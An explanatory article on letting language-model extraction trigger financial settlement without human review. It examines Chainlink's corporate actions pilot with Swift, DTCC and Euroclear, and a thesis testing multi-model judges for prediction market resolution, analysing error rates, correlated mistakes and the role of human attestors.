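# Letting language model outputs trigger financial settlement without human review

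## How data read by a language model can move money

Settlement is the final exchange of money or securities that discharges an obligation. In a share trade, the buyer gets the shares and the seller gets the money. First, banks and brokers have to agree on many facts, such as who owns how many shares and what a company owes its shareholders. Many of those facts first appear as prose in a press release or legal notice, and clerks have long entered them into databases by hand. Banks, market infrastructures and blockchain companies have begun to read these documents with large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A misreading takes some staff time to fix if a person checks the resulting record before other systems act on it, but without that check it can lead to a completed payment.

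One good example is a corporate action, which is a decision by a company that changes what its investors hold or what it owes them, such as a dividend, a split or a merger. The company announces it in ordinary sentences, and everyone who holds or looks after the shares must turn those sentences into numbers and dates. Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains, includes a sample announcement in its report on a pilot with the bank messaging network Swift, the post-trade companies DTCC and Euroclear, and other institutions. In the sample, "Company XYZ" declares a "four-for-one split" on 15 April 2025. Shareholders at the close of business on 5 May, the record date, will receive "three additional shares for every share".

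### From announcement to finality

The announcement is the source document from which everyone takes the data. At this stage, the company's lawyers and press office can stop an error. In Chainlink's design, when the file arrives, the system computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash later shows that the file hasn't changed, but doesn't show whether the company really announced a split.

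In the next step, extraction, a language model fills in fields for the type of event, the ratio, the dates and the security's identification number. Chainlink's system puts the document through several models, compares their answers field by field, and accepts a value once a large enough share of the models has given it, a method called model consensus. The engineer who set the threshold and decided what happens below it has control over errors at this step. Usually the system escalates the item, meaning it sends the item to a person because it is uncertain or a rule has tripped. If the models agree on a wrong ratio, nothing in this step sends it to a person.

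Validation can rely on fixed rules, on people, or on both. A plausibility check is a rule that blocks a value that is impossible or far outside the expected range. It would stop a 400-for-one split but miss a mistaken three-for-one split, because that ratio is ordinary. Human review, in which a person examines the particular record before it takes effect, has a better chance of catching that error. In the pilot, this review is done by an attestor, an institution with authority to review a record and sign it as correct, such as a central depository or the transfer agent that keeps the company's register of shareholders. The record stays "unconfirmed" until the attestor signs. The attestor is the last party in the chain whose job includes looking at both the record and where it came from.

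The signed version becomes a golden record, a single structured record that all participants treat as the correct account of the event. Chainlink's software copies it to several blockchains and converts it into a standard message for the Swift network. A bank that receives the message can still stop a wrong ratio, but only if someone there checks the original announcement. Chainlink says 75% of market participants still re-check data by hand, and it treats this practice as an inefficiency.

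Each bank's software uses the record to calculate what every client should get, then issues an instruction to credit the accounts. On a blockchain, this can be done by a smart contract, a program that moves assets automatically once its conditions are met. It gets facts about the outside world from a service called an oracle. The industry calls it straight-through processing when a machine handles the whole transaction without human action. Otherwise, an operations clerk can still hold the instruction, but needs a reason to. In Asset Servicing Times' *Making corporate actions risk visible*, Jonny Ruck, a former trader who now runs the data firm IntelliActions, argues that operations teams often cannot see how much money is at stake in an event because they lack the tools that trading desks have. Ruck's firm helps clients measure that risk, so the claim is partly a sales pitch, but it is plausible.

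Settlement then moves the shares. While they are in the client's account, the bank can usually take back a wrong credit. The standard message that confirms a corporate action can also reverse an earlier confirmation, according to IotaFinance's *SWIFT ISO15022 Norm*, so the conventional system evidently allows for some mistakes. Once a transfer reaches finality, nobody can undo it without the recipient's consent or a court order. Citibank, for example, spent two years in court over money it had sent by mistake in 2020.

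### One thousand shares, two readings

The sample announcement describes the split in two ways. "Four-for-one" counts all the shares after the split, while "three additional" counts only the new ones. A holder of 1,000 shares should end up with 1,000 × (1 + 3) = 4,000, but a person or model that mistakes "three" for the ratio would credit 1,000 × 3 = 3,000. If the software extracts both numbers, it can catch this error by checking that the ratio equals the additional shares plus one. Chainlink left splits to a later phase of its project because it judged that they require more interpretation from the models.

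Suppose the shares traded at $400 before the split. In a four-for-one split, the price falls to a quarter and the company's total market value stays the same, as Pyth Network's *What happens to a price feed during a stock split* explains. The holder's stake is still worth $400,000 at the new price of $100 a share, but the account shows $300,000.

A holder who has read the announcement may sell 4,000 shares. The custodian, the bank that keeps the shares, has only 3,000 on its books for this client, so somebody must borrow or buy another 1,000 to complete the delivery. A holder who trusts the statement sells 3,000 and thinks the position is closed, but still owns another 1,000 shares that appear on no statement. If the price drops by 10% before anyone finds them, the holder loses $10,000.

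Lending is worse, because the error can pass without a visible break. If the holder had lent out all 1,000 shares before the split, the borrower now owes 4,000. If both sides calculate the number of shares due from the same wrong record, the borrower returns 3,000, both sets of books show the loan as closed, and the lender is short of stock worth $100,000.

Suppose the holder pledges the shares for a loan of $280,000, and the lender requires collateral worth at least 125% of the loan, or $350,000. The holder's true stake of $400,000 is enough, but because it is recorded as $300,000, the lender demands another $50,000 in collateral or sells the shares. On a blockchain, the sale can be a liquidation, in which a program automatically sells a borrower's collateral because its recorded value has fallen too low relative to the loan.

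A reader could also make the opposite error, taking the announcement to mean four additional shares and crediting 5,000. A holder credited with 3,000 shares has reason to complain, but one credited with 5,000 does not and may sell them all. The buyer has then paid for shares that the custodian must find elsewhere.

### When everyone uses one record

Today many firms work out the terms of a corporate action separately, and differences between their results expose errors. If ten custodians read the announcement independently, each with a 1% chance of getting the ratio wrong, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one credits 3,000 shares where the other nine credit 4,000, its totals disagree with the depository's and its trading partners object. The chance that all ten err is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero.

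If the ten custodians instead take the ratio from a single record with the same 1% error rate, errors affect one event in a hundred rather than nearly one in ten. But each error reaches all ten banks, so the expected number of wrong banks per event is still 0.1. Because the banks' books match, no discrepancy gives anyone a reason to check.

This calculation assumes that banks make errors independently, which favors the old system. In Chainlink's diagram of current practice, announcements pass through newswires, data vendors and aggregators before they reach asset managers, and banks that buy from the same vendor will share its mistakes. Chainlink also objects, fairly, that each intermediary may process the data differently and distort it, and that confirmed data often take 24 to 48 hours to reach asset managers. A single reading by a careful attestor might have an error rate far below 1%,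 and a correction to a shared record can reach everyone at once. Whether switching to a single reading is worthwhile depends mostly on how carefully it is done.

Shared records are promoted for their speed and reach, but they spread a wrong ratio just as quickly and widely as a correct one. Chainlink's *Transforming asset servicing*, its account of the project's first phase, describes converting documents "autonomously" and distributing the result almost instantly. The data company Kaiko publishes signed corporate action data on the Arbitrum blockchain. Its *Corporate actions on Arbitrum* says that users need to trust only Kaiko's signer, which is convenient but concentrates the risk in one signature.

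Some independent evidence of the error may survive. If the transfer agent issues new shares based on the board's resolution, the depository will hold four times the old number of shares while client accounts add up to only three times that number, and a routine comparison of totals will reveal the gap. If the transfer agent also works from the golden record, the totals will match and the comparison will miss the error.

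### Four kinds of failure

Errors along the chain differ in kind, and a check that catches one kind can be useless against another.

The source may be false because someone forged or altered an announcement, or because the company published a wrong figure. The models, the attestor and the banks may then all work correctly, and rereading the document will only repeat the error. Stopping the error requires evidence from outside the document, such as a call to the company.

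The model can still misread an accurate document, as with the 3,000 shares. A person or a rule can catch this kind of error by comparing the record with the document.

Sometimes the record is right but a system misapplies it. Software could apply the four-for-one split ratio twice, turning 1,000 shares into 16,000. It could also cut the price to a quarter without changing the share count, making a $400,000 stake look like $100,000. Checking the record against the announcement would not catch either error. It is better to check whether the value of the holding has changed, since a split by itself should not change it.

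An instruction can also exceed what the payer owns or intended. A custodian that holds 4,000 shares for a client might instruct delivery of 5,000, or a clerk who means to pay $4,000 might release $400,000. A limit tied to the client's balance stops the delivery, but it does little to stop the payment if the bank has ample funds, because software can recognise that mistake only if it has a separate record of what the bank meant to pay. One failure can also cause another. If a misreading credits a holder with 5,000 shares instead of 4,000, the holder may sell 1,000 that do not exist.

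### Less time to correct

The record date for the split in the sample announcement comes 20 days after the announcement, which leaves plenty of time for a second check. Time pressure begins afterwards, when people trade on the new balance.

The United States settles most securities trades one business day after the trade (T+1). The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), adopted this rule in February 2023 and required compliance from 28 May 2024. The rule also requires services that match institutional trades to adopt policies that facilitate straight-through processing. The EU and the UK still settle in two days and plan to move to one on 11 October 2027, together with Switzerland. The European Parliament's *Securities settlement in the EU and central securities depositories (CSDs)* (2025) summarises the EU regulation, which is already in place. A statement from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator,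 *Preparing for the EU T+1 settlement cycle* (2026), lists an earlier deadline of 7 December 2026 for faster and more standardised exchange of trade details. The UK government has committed to legislate for the October date and has published a draft instrument alongside *Mandating T+1 settlement in the UK*.

Under T+1, a sale on Monday from a wrong balance settles on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations* (Salvador, 2026) notes that staff will have fewer hours to fix mistakes left until the next morning. The settlement period halves, but *One year to T+1* (Moloney, 2026) reports an estimate by Andrew Douglas, chair of the UK's Accelerated Settlement Taskforce, that firms will have only 20% of today's time for all their post-trade processing, including corporate actions and recalling lent shares. Douglas calls for more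 automation. *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of firms still relied on some manual trade matching.

American regulators disagreed about how faster settlement affects errors. In *Statement on Final Rule on Shortening the Securities Transaction Settlement Cycle*, SEC commissioner Uyeda (2023) warned of "less time to address errors", though he thought the benefits were larger. Gensler (2024), then the SEC's chair, argued that when the two sides must agree on a trade's details sooner, they have more time to find and resolve mistakes before it settles. He could also point to the clearinghouse's first figures, in which the collateral its members had to post fell by 25%, or more than $3 billion. The argument about early agreement is sound when the buyer and seller have recorded a trade differently, but early agreement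 doesn't help when both sides derive a share balance from the same wrong record.

Blockchain transfers can settle almost instantly. In December 2025, SEC staff agreed not to recommend enforcement action over a pilot in which DTCC's depository issues tokens that represent securities in its custody. According to the SEC's *No-Action Letter Request Related to The Depository Trust Company’s Development* (2025), one participant can send a token straight to another's registered wallet without instructing the depository, which tracks the movement in near real time. The new systems can send the depository's central systems only two kinds of instruction, one of which is to make a cash payment from a corporate action. Fast blockchain transfers can still be reversible if the system is designed to allow it. In this pilot, the depository keeps the technical power to move tokens to correct erroneous entries,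 and it must report each use of that power to SEC staff.

DTCC used such tokens in real trades on 15 July 2026, ahead of a launch planned for October. *Live Production Trades* (DTCC, 2026) describes the day as a showcase for atomic settlement, in which both halves of an exchange happen together or not at all. This protects each party if the other fails to deliver, but it also removes the overnight gap in which somebody might notice a wrong balance.

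Lending programs on open blockchains often have no equivalent of the depository. Pyth Network writes that "There is no back office", and a wrong price after a split leads directly to false liquidations. The proposed remedy is to slow down deliberately. Chainlink's *Corporate Actions on the Blockchain* promises automated splits that "execute instantly", but its *Handling Stock Splits* describes a five-day routine for a hypothetical ten-for-one split of Apple shares. Preparation starts two days before the split takes effect, the market reopens at the adjusted price the day after it takes effect, and the lending programs resume a day later, once verification is complete.

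## The corporate actions pilot of Chainlink, Swift, DTCC and Euroclear

Chainlink ran its pilot in two phases. Eight institutions, including Swift and Euroclear, joined the first in 2024. DTCC joined for the second, when the group grew to 24. Nearly all public information about the pilot, including its results, comes from Chainlink, which sells the technology.

### Phase 1: all three models had to agree

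Chainlink announced the first results on 21 October 2024. According to its report on that phase, *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains*, three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read the same corporate action announcement, and the software accepted the result only if all three outputs matched completely.

Chainlink ran this on a network of computers called nodes. Each node gave the document to all three models, and the nodes compared results before the network signed a record and published it on three blockchains. This comparison protects against a broken or dishonest node, but adds little protection against the models misreading the document, because every node uses the same three models.

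The test was small. Chainlink's published list of test cases has 13 dividends and stock splits from ten companies, and eight interest payments and repayments on the bonds of four companies. The test covered only mandatory events, in which investors have no choice to make, and only the first announcement of each.

The models agreed on every bond event. Among equity events, they failed to agree on Vodafone's dividend, which was part of a 51-page earnings report, and the system recorded a flag for manual review. Chainlink reports a 7.2% failure rate for equities. One failure in 13 is 7.7% and one in 14 is 7.1%, so the exact number of equity events is unclear, but the rate evidently reflects a failure on a single announcement.

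The perfect score on bonds is also weak evidence. The eight events came from only four documents, and models that failed to agree on 30% of such events would still agree on all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). One of the equity cases, Michelin's split announcement, dates from May 2022, well before any of the three models was released, so the split may have been in their training data, whereas a live announcement would not be.

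Vodafone is the most useful case in the test because the safeguard worked. The models disagreed, so the system referred the case to a person. Chainlink suggested several remedies for such failures, including more advanced models and "alternative consensus methods". Today's models would probably handle the document better. The alternative methods could mean no longer requiring all the models to agree.

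### Phase 2: from document to Swift message

Chainlink (2025) announced the second set of results on 29 September 2025. The 24 participants were 11 market infrastructures, including Swift, DTCC, Euroclear and the Swiss exchange group SIX, and 13 banks and asset managers, including UBS, BNP Paribas and Schroders. *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing* is Chainlink's full report.

When a document arrives, the software computes its hash, determines which jurisdiction applies and assigns a tracking number that stays with the record through every later step. Several models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families then extract the data. Their prompts require the output to follow the format for corporate action notices in ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. This format guarantees that the record date is a date, but not that it is the correct one.

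The software now accepts a value when a supermajority of the models agree on it, rather than requiring all of them to agree. Chainlink calls the threshold configurable but gives no figure. Its co-founder, Nazarov (2025), wrote in *The Future of Digital Assets in Capital Markets* that the system accepts a field only when "enough AI Models reach full consensus", but did not specify how many.

The number of models that must agree strongly affects both the error rate and the amount of manual review. Suppose three models each misread a given field 5% of the time, independently of one another, and any that err give the same wrong value. If all three must agree, a wrong value is accepted only when all three err, in 0.05³ or about 0.01% of cases, and about 14% of fields go to a person. If two are enough, no field goes to a person, but a wrong value is accepted in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ or about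 0.7% of cases, which is 58 times as often. Real models learn from much of the same text and share some of their mistakes, so both rules would probably accept more wrong values than this.

The accepted values go into a smart contract as an "unconfirmed" record, and two kinds of institution can then act on it. A contributor, such as an exchange or the company's issuing agent, can supply fields missing from the announcement, and the software logs who supplied what and when. An attestor inspects the critical fields and information about their sources on a web page, then signs the record, which changes its status to "confirmed".

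After the attestor signs, Chainlink's design includes no further human decision. Its software monitors the blockchain for the change of status, then sends the record to the Swift network and to other blockchains, including the public blockchains Avalanche and ZKsync. The attestor's signature therefore both approves the record and triggers its distribution. The record can still be updated, but a smart contract may act on the first version before a correction arrives.

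### Consensus in 100% of events

Chainlink reports that the models reached consensus in 100% of the events it analysed. Consensus measures agreement, so an event would count as a success even if every model read a record date of 5 May as 5 June. In *The Trust Dilemma*, Chainlink reasons that when all the models produce the same result, "we could begin to trust it". That is reasonable as a start, since invented details often differ from model to model, and Chainlink found in phase 1 that most mismatches came from a model making something up. But an ambiguous sentence can mislead all the models in the same way.

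The reported figure varies. Chainlink put agreement at "nearly 100%" in its press release of 29 September 2025, and the trade press repeated this figure, for example in PostTrade 360's *Costly corporate actions come under scrutiny in Chainlink's initiative*. Both figures could be true, because under a supermajority rule an event can reach consensus even when one model's output differs on a field. Raw agreement might therefore be slightly below 100% while every event passes. Chainlink doesn't explain the difference.

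The looser two-thirds threshold also prevents a fair comparison with phase 1. If two of the three models had agreed on Vodafone's dividend in 2024, that failure would have counted as a success under the new threshold, even if no model had become more accurate.

Chainlink says in both reports that it tested "numerous different corporate actions across equity and fixed-income securities". It listed them for phase 1, but for phase 2 it published neither a list nor the number of events, and it didn't explain how it chose them. It also added documents in Spanish and Chinese in phase 2 without saying how many. These details matter because a 100% score on 20 easy dividends would be much weaker evidence than the same score on 2,000 events picked at random.

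If the models did reach consensus every time, no event in phase 2 went to a person because of disagreement. The test therefore gives no evidence about how well the improved system handles the cases it is supposed to escalate.

### Accuracy of 100%, after people had checked

Chainlink credits the claimed "100% data accuracy" to the new attestors and contributors, and its running list of institutional projects limits the claim to "confirmed records" (Chainlink, 2024). The figure therefore covers records that people had already examined and whose gaps they had filled in.

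Chainlink hasn't published the models' error rate before review, which a bank needs to know to judge whether it could do without the attestor. Suppose the models produced 200 records. The confirmed records could be 100% accurate whether the attestors corrected 20 of them or none.

The company also does not explain how it established that the confirmed records were right. If it relied on the attestors' signatures, the claim is circular, because any record an attestor confirms counts as accurate. A proper test would have a separate team build each record from the document without seeing the models' output, then count how many differences there are from the models' record before and after the attestor's review. This would also show how many errors the attestors catch, which depends on how carefully they check.

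Attestors also differ in what they know. A transfer agent may have instructions directly from the company, which would let it notice an error in an announcement, while a depository may have only the same PDF that the models read.

### Codes that the document doesn't contain

Company announcements often omit the security's ISIN, the 12-character code that identifies it worldwide, and all of Chainlink's sample announcements do. A contributor can supply the code, but Chainlink also had the models infer it. Chainlink reports that the models "reached an accurate consensus output" in all test cases, but doesn't say how many cases there were or how it checked the codes. This is the closest the company comes to claiming accuracy for the models alone.

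A reviewer can check a ratio or a date against the sentence it came from, but can't check an inferred ISIN this way because the document doesn't contain it. The models most likely reproduced the codes from their training text, although Chainlink doesn't explain the mechanism. That would work for a well-known share but not for a newly issued bond. Several models might also produce the same outdated code, since some splits and mergers give a share a new ISIN.

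The last character of an ISIN is a check digit, which a computer can calculate from the other eleven. It catches a mistyped digit but not the valid code of a different security, such as the company's other class of shares. If the record carried the other security's code, the banks would split the wrong shares even if every field taken from the document were right.

Catching this requires looking in a register of securities or confirming the code with the agent that obtained it. Chainlink had already called such reference data "vital" after phase 1. A cautious version of the system would use a model's guess only to search the register.

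### A record date on a Saturday

The phase 2 report contains a second invented announcement, in which Company XYZ declares a two-for-one split. Chainlink prints the finished record next to it. The record date in both is 1 March 2025, which was a Saturday.

The models made no mistake here, because the date in the record matches the date in the announcement. A fourth or fifth model would only add agreement, and an attestor who compared the two dates would also find a match. A calendar rule would flag the date because it isn't a business day in that market. Companies do sometimes choose a day when markets are closed, so the rule doesn't show whether the company meant Friday, Monday or Saturday, but it can hold the record until somebody asks.

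Another simple rule could compare the dates with the settlement cycle. In the sample, trading at the split-adjusted price starts on Thursday 27 February. Suppose the share cost $400 before the split, and somebody buys 100 shares that Thursday at the adjusted price of $200, for $20,000. Under T+1 the trade settles on Friday, so the buyer holds the shares on the record date and, by the terms of the record, receives another 100 on 12 March. Those extra shares are worth $20,000 and belong to the seller, who has to claim them back. Under the two-day cycle that the United States used until May 2024, the trade would have settled on Monday 3 March, after the record date, avoiding the problem. Whoever wrote the example may have had the old cycle in mind.

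Chainlink describes checks on format and agreement but no calendar rule. The example is invented, so it is not evidence that the pilot accepted bad dates.

### The case for one shared record

Chainlink has a good case against the present system, which is slow and repetitive. Its article *Unstructured Data in Global Finance* describes "8-eye checks", in which four people look at the same data. If ten banks each do this, 40 people check one announcement. The article also cites a survey by the research firm The ValueExchange, which found that firms process 46% of event data by hand and that more than 45% of brokers have lost over $1 million to errors. In the phase 1 report, Chainlink quotes research by the same firm which found that corporate action errors cost some business units as much as $43 million and that data caused 56% of the errors.

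DTCC's *Taking Corporate Action* similarly argues that the industry has never connected questions about an event with the authoritative source of the answer, so each firm asks and reconciles "in isolation". A single well-informed attestor could answer each question once for all firms.

The larger cost estimates are less reliable. Chainlink, citing DTCC, says that processing corporate actions costs $58 billion a year globally. The figure comes from research that DTCC did with The ValueExchange, but The ValueExchange's *A corporate action costs USD34 million to manage* applies it to US securities alone. So does DTCC's podcast page *Corporate Actions as a Team Sport*. On another page for the same podcast, DTCC puts the US cost at $169 billion.

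The figure of $34 million per event, which Chainlink takes from a Citi report, also comes from The ValueExchange. Its chief executive, Barnaby Nelson, explained in PostTrade 360's *Post trade experts aim at the capital markets alpha parasite* that the estimate is based on five to 30 minutes of work per event, multiplied by the number of events. Dividing $58 billion by $34 million gives about 1,700 events a year, but Chainlink counts more than 3.7 million event announcements a year in the United States. One event can produce several announcements, but hardly 2,000, so $34 million is hard to read as an average over all events.

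Nelson estimated that a golden copy of the data could save $15 billion, about a quarter of the US cost. Chainlink promises savings of "tens of billions of dollars" in its press release. Either saving depends on banks giving up their own checks.

Chainlink says that institutions get validated data "in minutes rather than days", and Nazarov promises "instant confirmation" in his slides, instead of the current 24 to 48 hours. A record's status may well change instantly after the signature, but Chainlink hasn't published how long records waited for a human attestor to open the page and read them.

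### Liability and harder events

Chainlink left liability out of phase 1 and listed its assignment among the matters for phase 3. Phase 1 therefore doesn't establish who would pay if an attestor signed a wrong ratio and ten banks credited the wrong number of shares. The economics of the project depend more on this than on the models. A bank that remains liable to its clients and can't recover its losses from the attestor has good reason to keep checking the announcement itself. Citi's *Asset Servicing* (2025) names lack of trust as one of the root causes of the industry's trouble, and a signature may not create much trust without money to back it.

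After phase 1, Chainlink suggested that cryptographic proofs about the models' outputs might reduce the concern. A proof that a particular model produced an output would help in a dispute over who did what, but the output could still be wrong.

Participants in the phase 2 workshops also raised the possibility of merging roles that custodians, exchanges and issuer agents now perform. This would save effort, but if the institution that supplies a missing ISIN also attests to the record, no independent party has checked the ISIN.

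The pilot has also left complex events for later. Its phase 1 test covered no event in which investors must choose, such as a rights issue or a choice between cash and shares. In these events, a misread deadline or default option would do damage even if every amount were right. DTCC's *The $58 Billion Cost of Corporate Actions* reports that only four in ten voluntary events are processed without manual work, so automation has the most to offer here. The pilot's published results cover these events least.

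Chainlink's position on stock splits is hard to follow. In phase 1, the models read split announcements from Air France-KLM, Saab, Finnair and Michelin and agreed on all of them. A year later, Chainlink listed splits among the "more sophisticated" events that phase 3 would add, yet used a split as its sample record. Part of the remaining work is to let several institutions record and attest to a split on a blockchain. But Chainlink also wants the consensus threshold to vary with an event's complexity, and it hasn't said whether the threshold would rise or fall for more complex events. If it falls, the models will appear to agree more often on difficult events, where their agreement is least reliable.

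### Developments up to December 2026

None of the pilot's main participants appears to have announced a live service in which language models extract corporate actions for settlement, though DTCC has continued to write about the idea in general terms. DTCC's *Redefining Asset Servicing Through Innovation*, from November 2025, argues that AI could change how firms capture announcements, and gives the early repayment of a bond as an example. *Revolutionizing the Power of Corporate Actions Data*, which DTCC published a month later, says that firms "can benefit" from AI extraction combined with shared ledgers. DTCC has also promoted an announcement facility called AnnounceDirect and a platform where users work on announcements together. This approach collects data closer to its source, which might leave less for a model to interpret.

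The participants have moved faster on issuing assets as blockchain tokens. DTCC (2026) launched its tokenization service in October. Chainlink's project list had DTCC's collateral system, which will use Chainlink's software, launching later in 2026, but Global Custodian's *DTCC, Chainlink collaborate on collateral management platform* now gives the first quarter of 2027. In September Chainlink (2026) said it was working to connect banks to Swift's new blockchain ledger. EconoTimes' *Chainlink Works to Connect Bank Systems to Swift’s Blockchain Ledger* (2026) reports that the ledger coordinates tokenized bank deposits and leaves final settlement to existing systems. In November Chainlink (2026) announced a system with UBS for structured notes, which are debt securities whose payout depends on the value of another asset. None of these projects is a live version of the corporate actions workflow.

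In the phase 2 design, an attestor must still sign a record before it goes out, and nothing public suggests that the participants have dropped this requirement. Others in the industry also want people to stay involved. Dirk Löscher, head of custody and investor solutions at the depository group Clearstream, told Asset Servicing Times (2026) that the right model is "controlled augmentation" rather than "blind automation". The magazine adds that firms still need rules engines and human oversight to calculate what each investor should get. Its article *Can AI really understand corporate actions?* also cites the think tank Eurofi's figure that 91% of financial firms are either assessing AI or using it in production, but the figure doesn't separate the two groups.

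The systems that would act on a golden record are starting to operate. During DTCC's live trades in July 2026, J.P. Morgan posted tokenized Microsoft shares as collateral with the exchange group CME, and Chainlink's software coordinated the transaction. If Microsoft split its stock, a system like this would need to get the split's ratio and date before it could value the collateral correctly.

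## Language models as judges of prediction markets

Prediction markets offer better evidence of how often models err than Chainlink's pilot does, because the outcomes are public and anyone can score a model against them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on a stated outcome, such as whether a party will win an election. In the usual design, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys 1,000 of them at 60 cents pays $600, and the people on the other side put up the remaining $400. A wrong verdict on whether the event happened sends the whole $1,000 to the wrong people, whereas a misread stock split might leave a client 25% short.

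The largest markets still leave this decision to people. At Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, staff check each outcome against sources named in the contract, as Kota explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, uses an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set time, between two hours and two days. Only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged, and a challenge can lead to a vote by holders of UMA's token.

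### Three models with the same evidence

In a May 2026 Yale thesis, Kota tested whether several models together make a better judge than one. The test used 1,189 Kalshi questions, all from markets that closed in May 2025 or later to reduce the chance that the models had seen the outcomes in training. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. Every model got the same sources and had to answer yes or no, with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

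Two of the models were DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The third came from OpenAI, but the thesis calls it GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables, so it isn't clear which of the two models produced the results. All of them are well behind the best models of December 2026.

The OpenAI model got 82.34% of the questions right, DeepSeek 82.42% and Llama 81.24%. Answering "No" every time would have scored 59%. A majority vote of the three reached 82.93%, and a vote that gave more weight to confident models reached 83.43%, the best result in the test. That is 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls the improvement statistically significant but reports no test of that difference. The two voting methods differed on only eight questions. The weighted vote was right on seven of them, which could still be luck (p = 0.07).

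Accuracy depended much more on the subject than on the voting method. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions and 79.4% of political questions, but only 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions and 58.0% of company questions. On elections, the weighted vote scored lower than the best single model (91.3% versus 95.0%) because the other two models sometimes outvoted it when it was right.

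### Why three judges did little better than one

If three judges are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. All three are right in 0.82³, or 55.1%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.82² × 0.18, or 36.3%. The actual vote was right 83% of the time, so adding two more models removed very few of the errors.

The models fell short of 91% because they tended to fail on the same questions. Kota measured this with a correlation that would be 0 if the models' errors were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly. It ranged from 0.529 to 0.689 across the three pairs of models. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, Llama would have been wrong on about 19% of those questions, the same as its overall error rate.

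The unanimous errors are more worrying for anyone who wants to pay out whenever the models agree. All three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 114 of them. If their errors were independent, all three would have been wrong in 0.6% of cases (0.18³), or about seven questions. A rule that sent only disagreements to a person would have missed the 114 unanimous errors, which were more than half of the majority vote's 203.

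Part of this overlap comes from the test's design. Because every model read the same ten sources, a gap in the search results misled all of them. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "No". If each model had run its own search, one might have found an article that mentioned it.

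Separate searches would not have fixed every shared error. Another contract was on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The models worked out from the sources that the cuts came to roughly $825 billion, but they all answered "No" because the sources contained no explicit statement that a bill had become law. The correct answer was "Yes", so the models had all been too cautious in the same way.

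A third question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 during a period in 2025. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of a report as evidence that the index had stayed lower. More models would not have helped, but looking up the index values in a database would have given the right answer. A fourth question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model mistook "Star" for a performer's name, and the other two missed the word in the lyrics.

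In all four cases the right answer was "Yes" and the models said "No". Four hand-picked examples don't prove a general bias, but they suggest that models may default to "No" when evidence is missing and they have no way to say so. Kota proposes letting models abstain, so that a person would review some of the cases that the models would otherwise unanimously get wrong.

### Debate and the missing six points

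Kota also had the models debate. Each answered alone, read the other two models' reasoning, and could then change its answer. Accuracy was 76.11%, lower than that of any single model answering alone. Kota attributes this to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident but mistaken reasoning from the others.

The published figures don't support this as the main cause. After reading each other's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. But the debate system got 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote, so most of the gap must have arisen before the debate began. In the debate test, the models agreed in the first round on 1,002 questions and were right on 80% of them, compared with 88% when they agreed in the voting test. The first round was supposed to work the same way as the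 voting test, but Kota wrote separate prompts for the debate, which may explain the difference.

The test does show that answers changed after debate were right only about half the time. The OpenAI model, whose errors overlapped least with the others', was hurt most by debate, abandoning 26 correct answers and fixing 16 wrong ones. A designer who uses several models because they are independent has a reason not to let them read each other's work before they give their final answers.

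### Paying out only on confident agreement

A model could settle only the questions it is likely to get right and escalate the rest to people. Kota tried this by checking whether all three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above 0.91. Both conditions held for 563 questions (47% of the total), and 97.87% of the answers to those questions were right.

Scaling the results up to 10,000 questions gives these approximate figures:

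| Rule for automatic settlement | Settled automatically | Settled wrongly | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every majority vote | 10,000 | 1,700 | 0 |
| All three models agree | 8,200 | 960 | 1,800 |
| All three agree, with high confidence | 4,700 | 100 | 5,300 |

Without the confidence requirement, the system would settle another 3,500 questions and get about a quarter of them wrong. But when the models disagreed, the majority was right about 57% of the time whether average confidence was high or low.

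Kota did not test the 0.91 threshold on separate data. It is the median confidence across the same 1,189 questions used to calculate accuracy. Using the median is less of a concern because Kota didn't search for the threshold with the best score, but new questions could still produce different results. The 97.87% accuracy figure is also based on only 12 errors. By a standard calculation, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2% and 3.7%. Since only about half of questions would meet the threshold, that is about 60 to 175 wrong settlements per 10,000 questions. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the questions came in pairs from the same market.

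The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the accuracy of human answers to UMA's oracle at 98.2%, or 180 errors per 10,000 questions. If people were equally accurate on the 5,300 questions that the models leave to them, they would make about 95 errors, and with the models' 100 the total would be roughly 195. If all 180 human errors fell among those 5,300 questions, which are probably the harder ones, the total would be about 280. The comparison is rough because the human and model error rates come from different markets, but it suggests that the rule could cut human work by almost half and add somewhere between 15 and 100 errors per 10,000 questions.

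Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much money is at stake on each question. A hundred wrong settlements in markets worth $500 each would cost $50,000, and an operator could refund the losers. One wrong settlement in a $200 million market would be much harder to refund, and neither of Kota's signals reflects market size.

### Results from other tests

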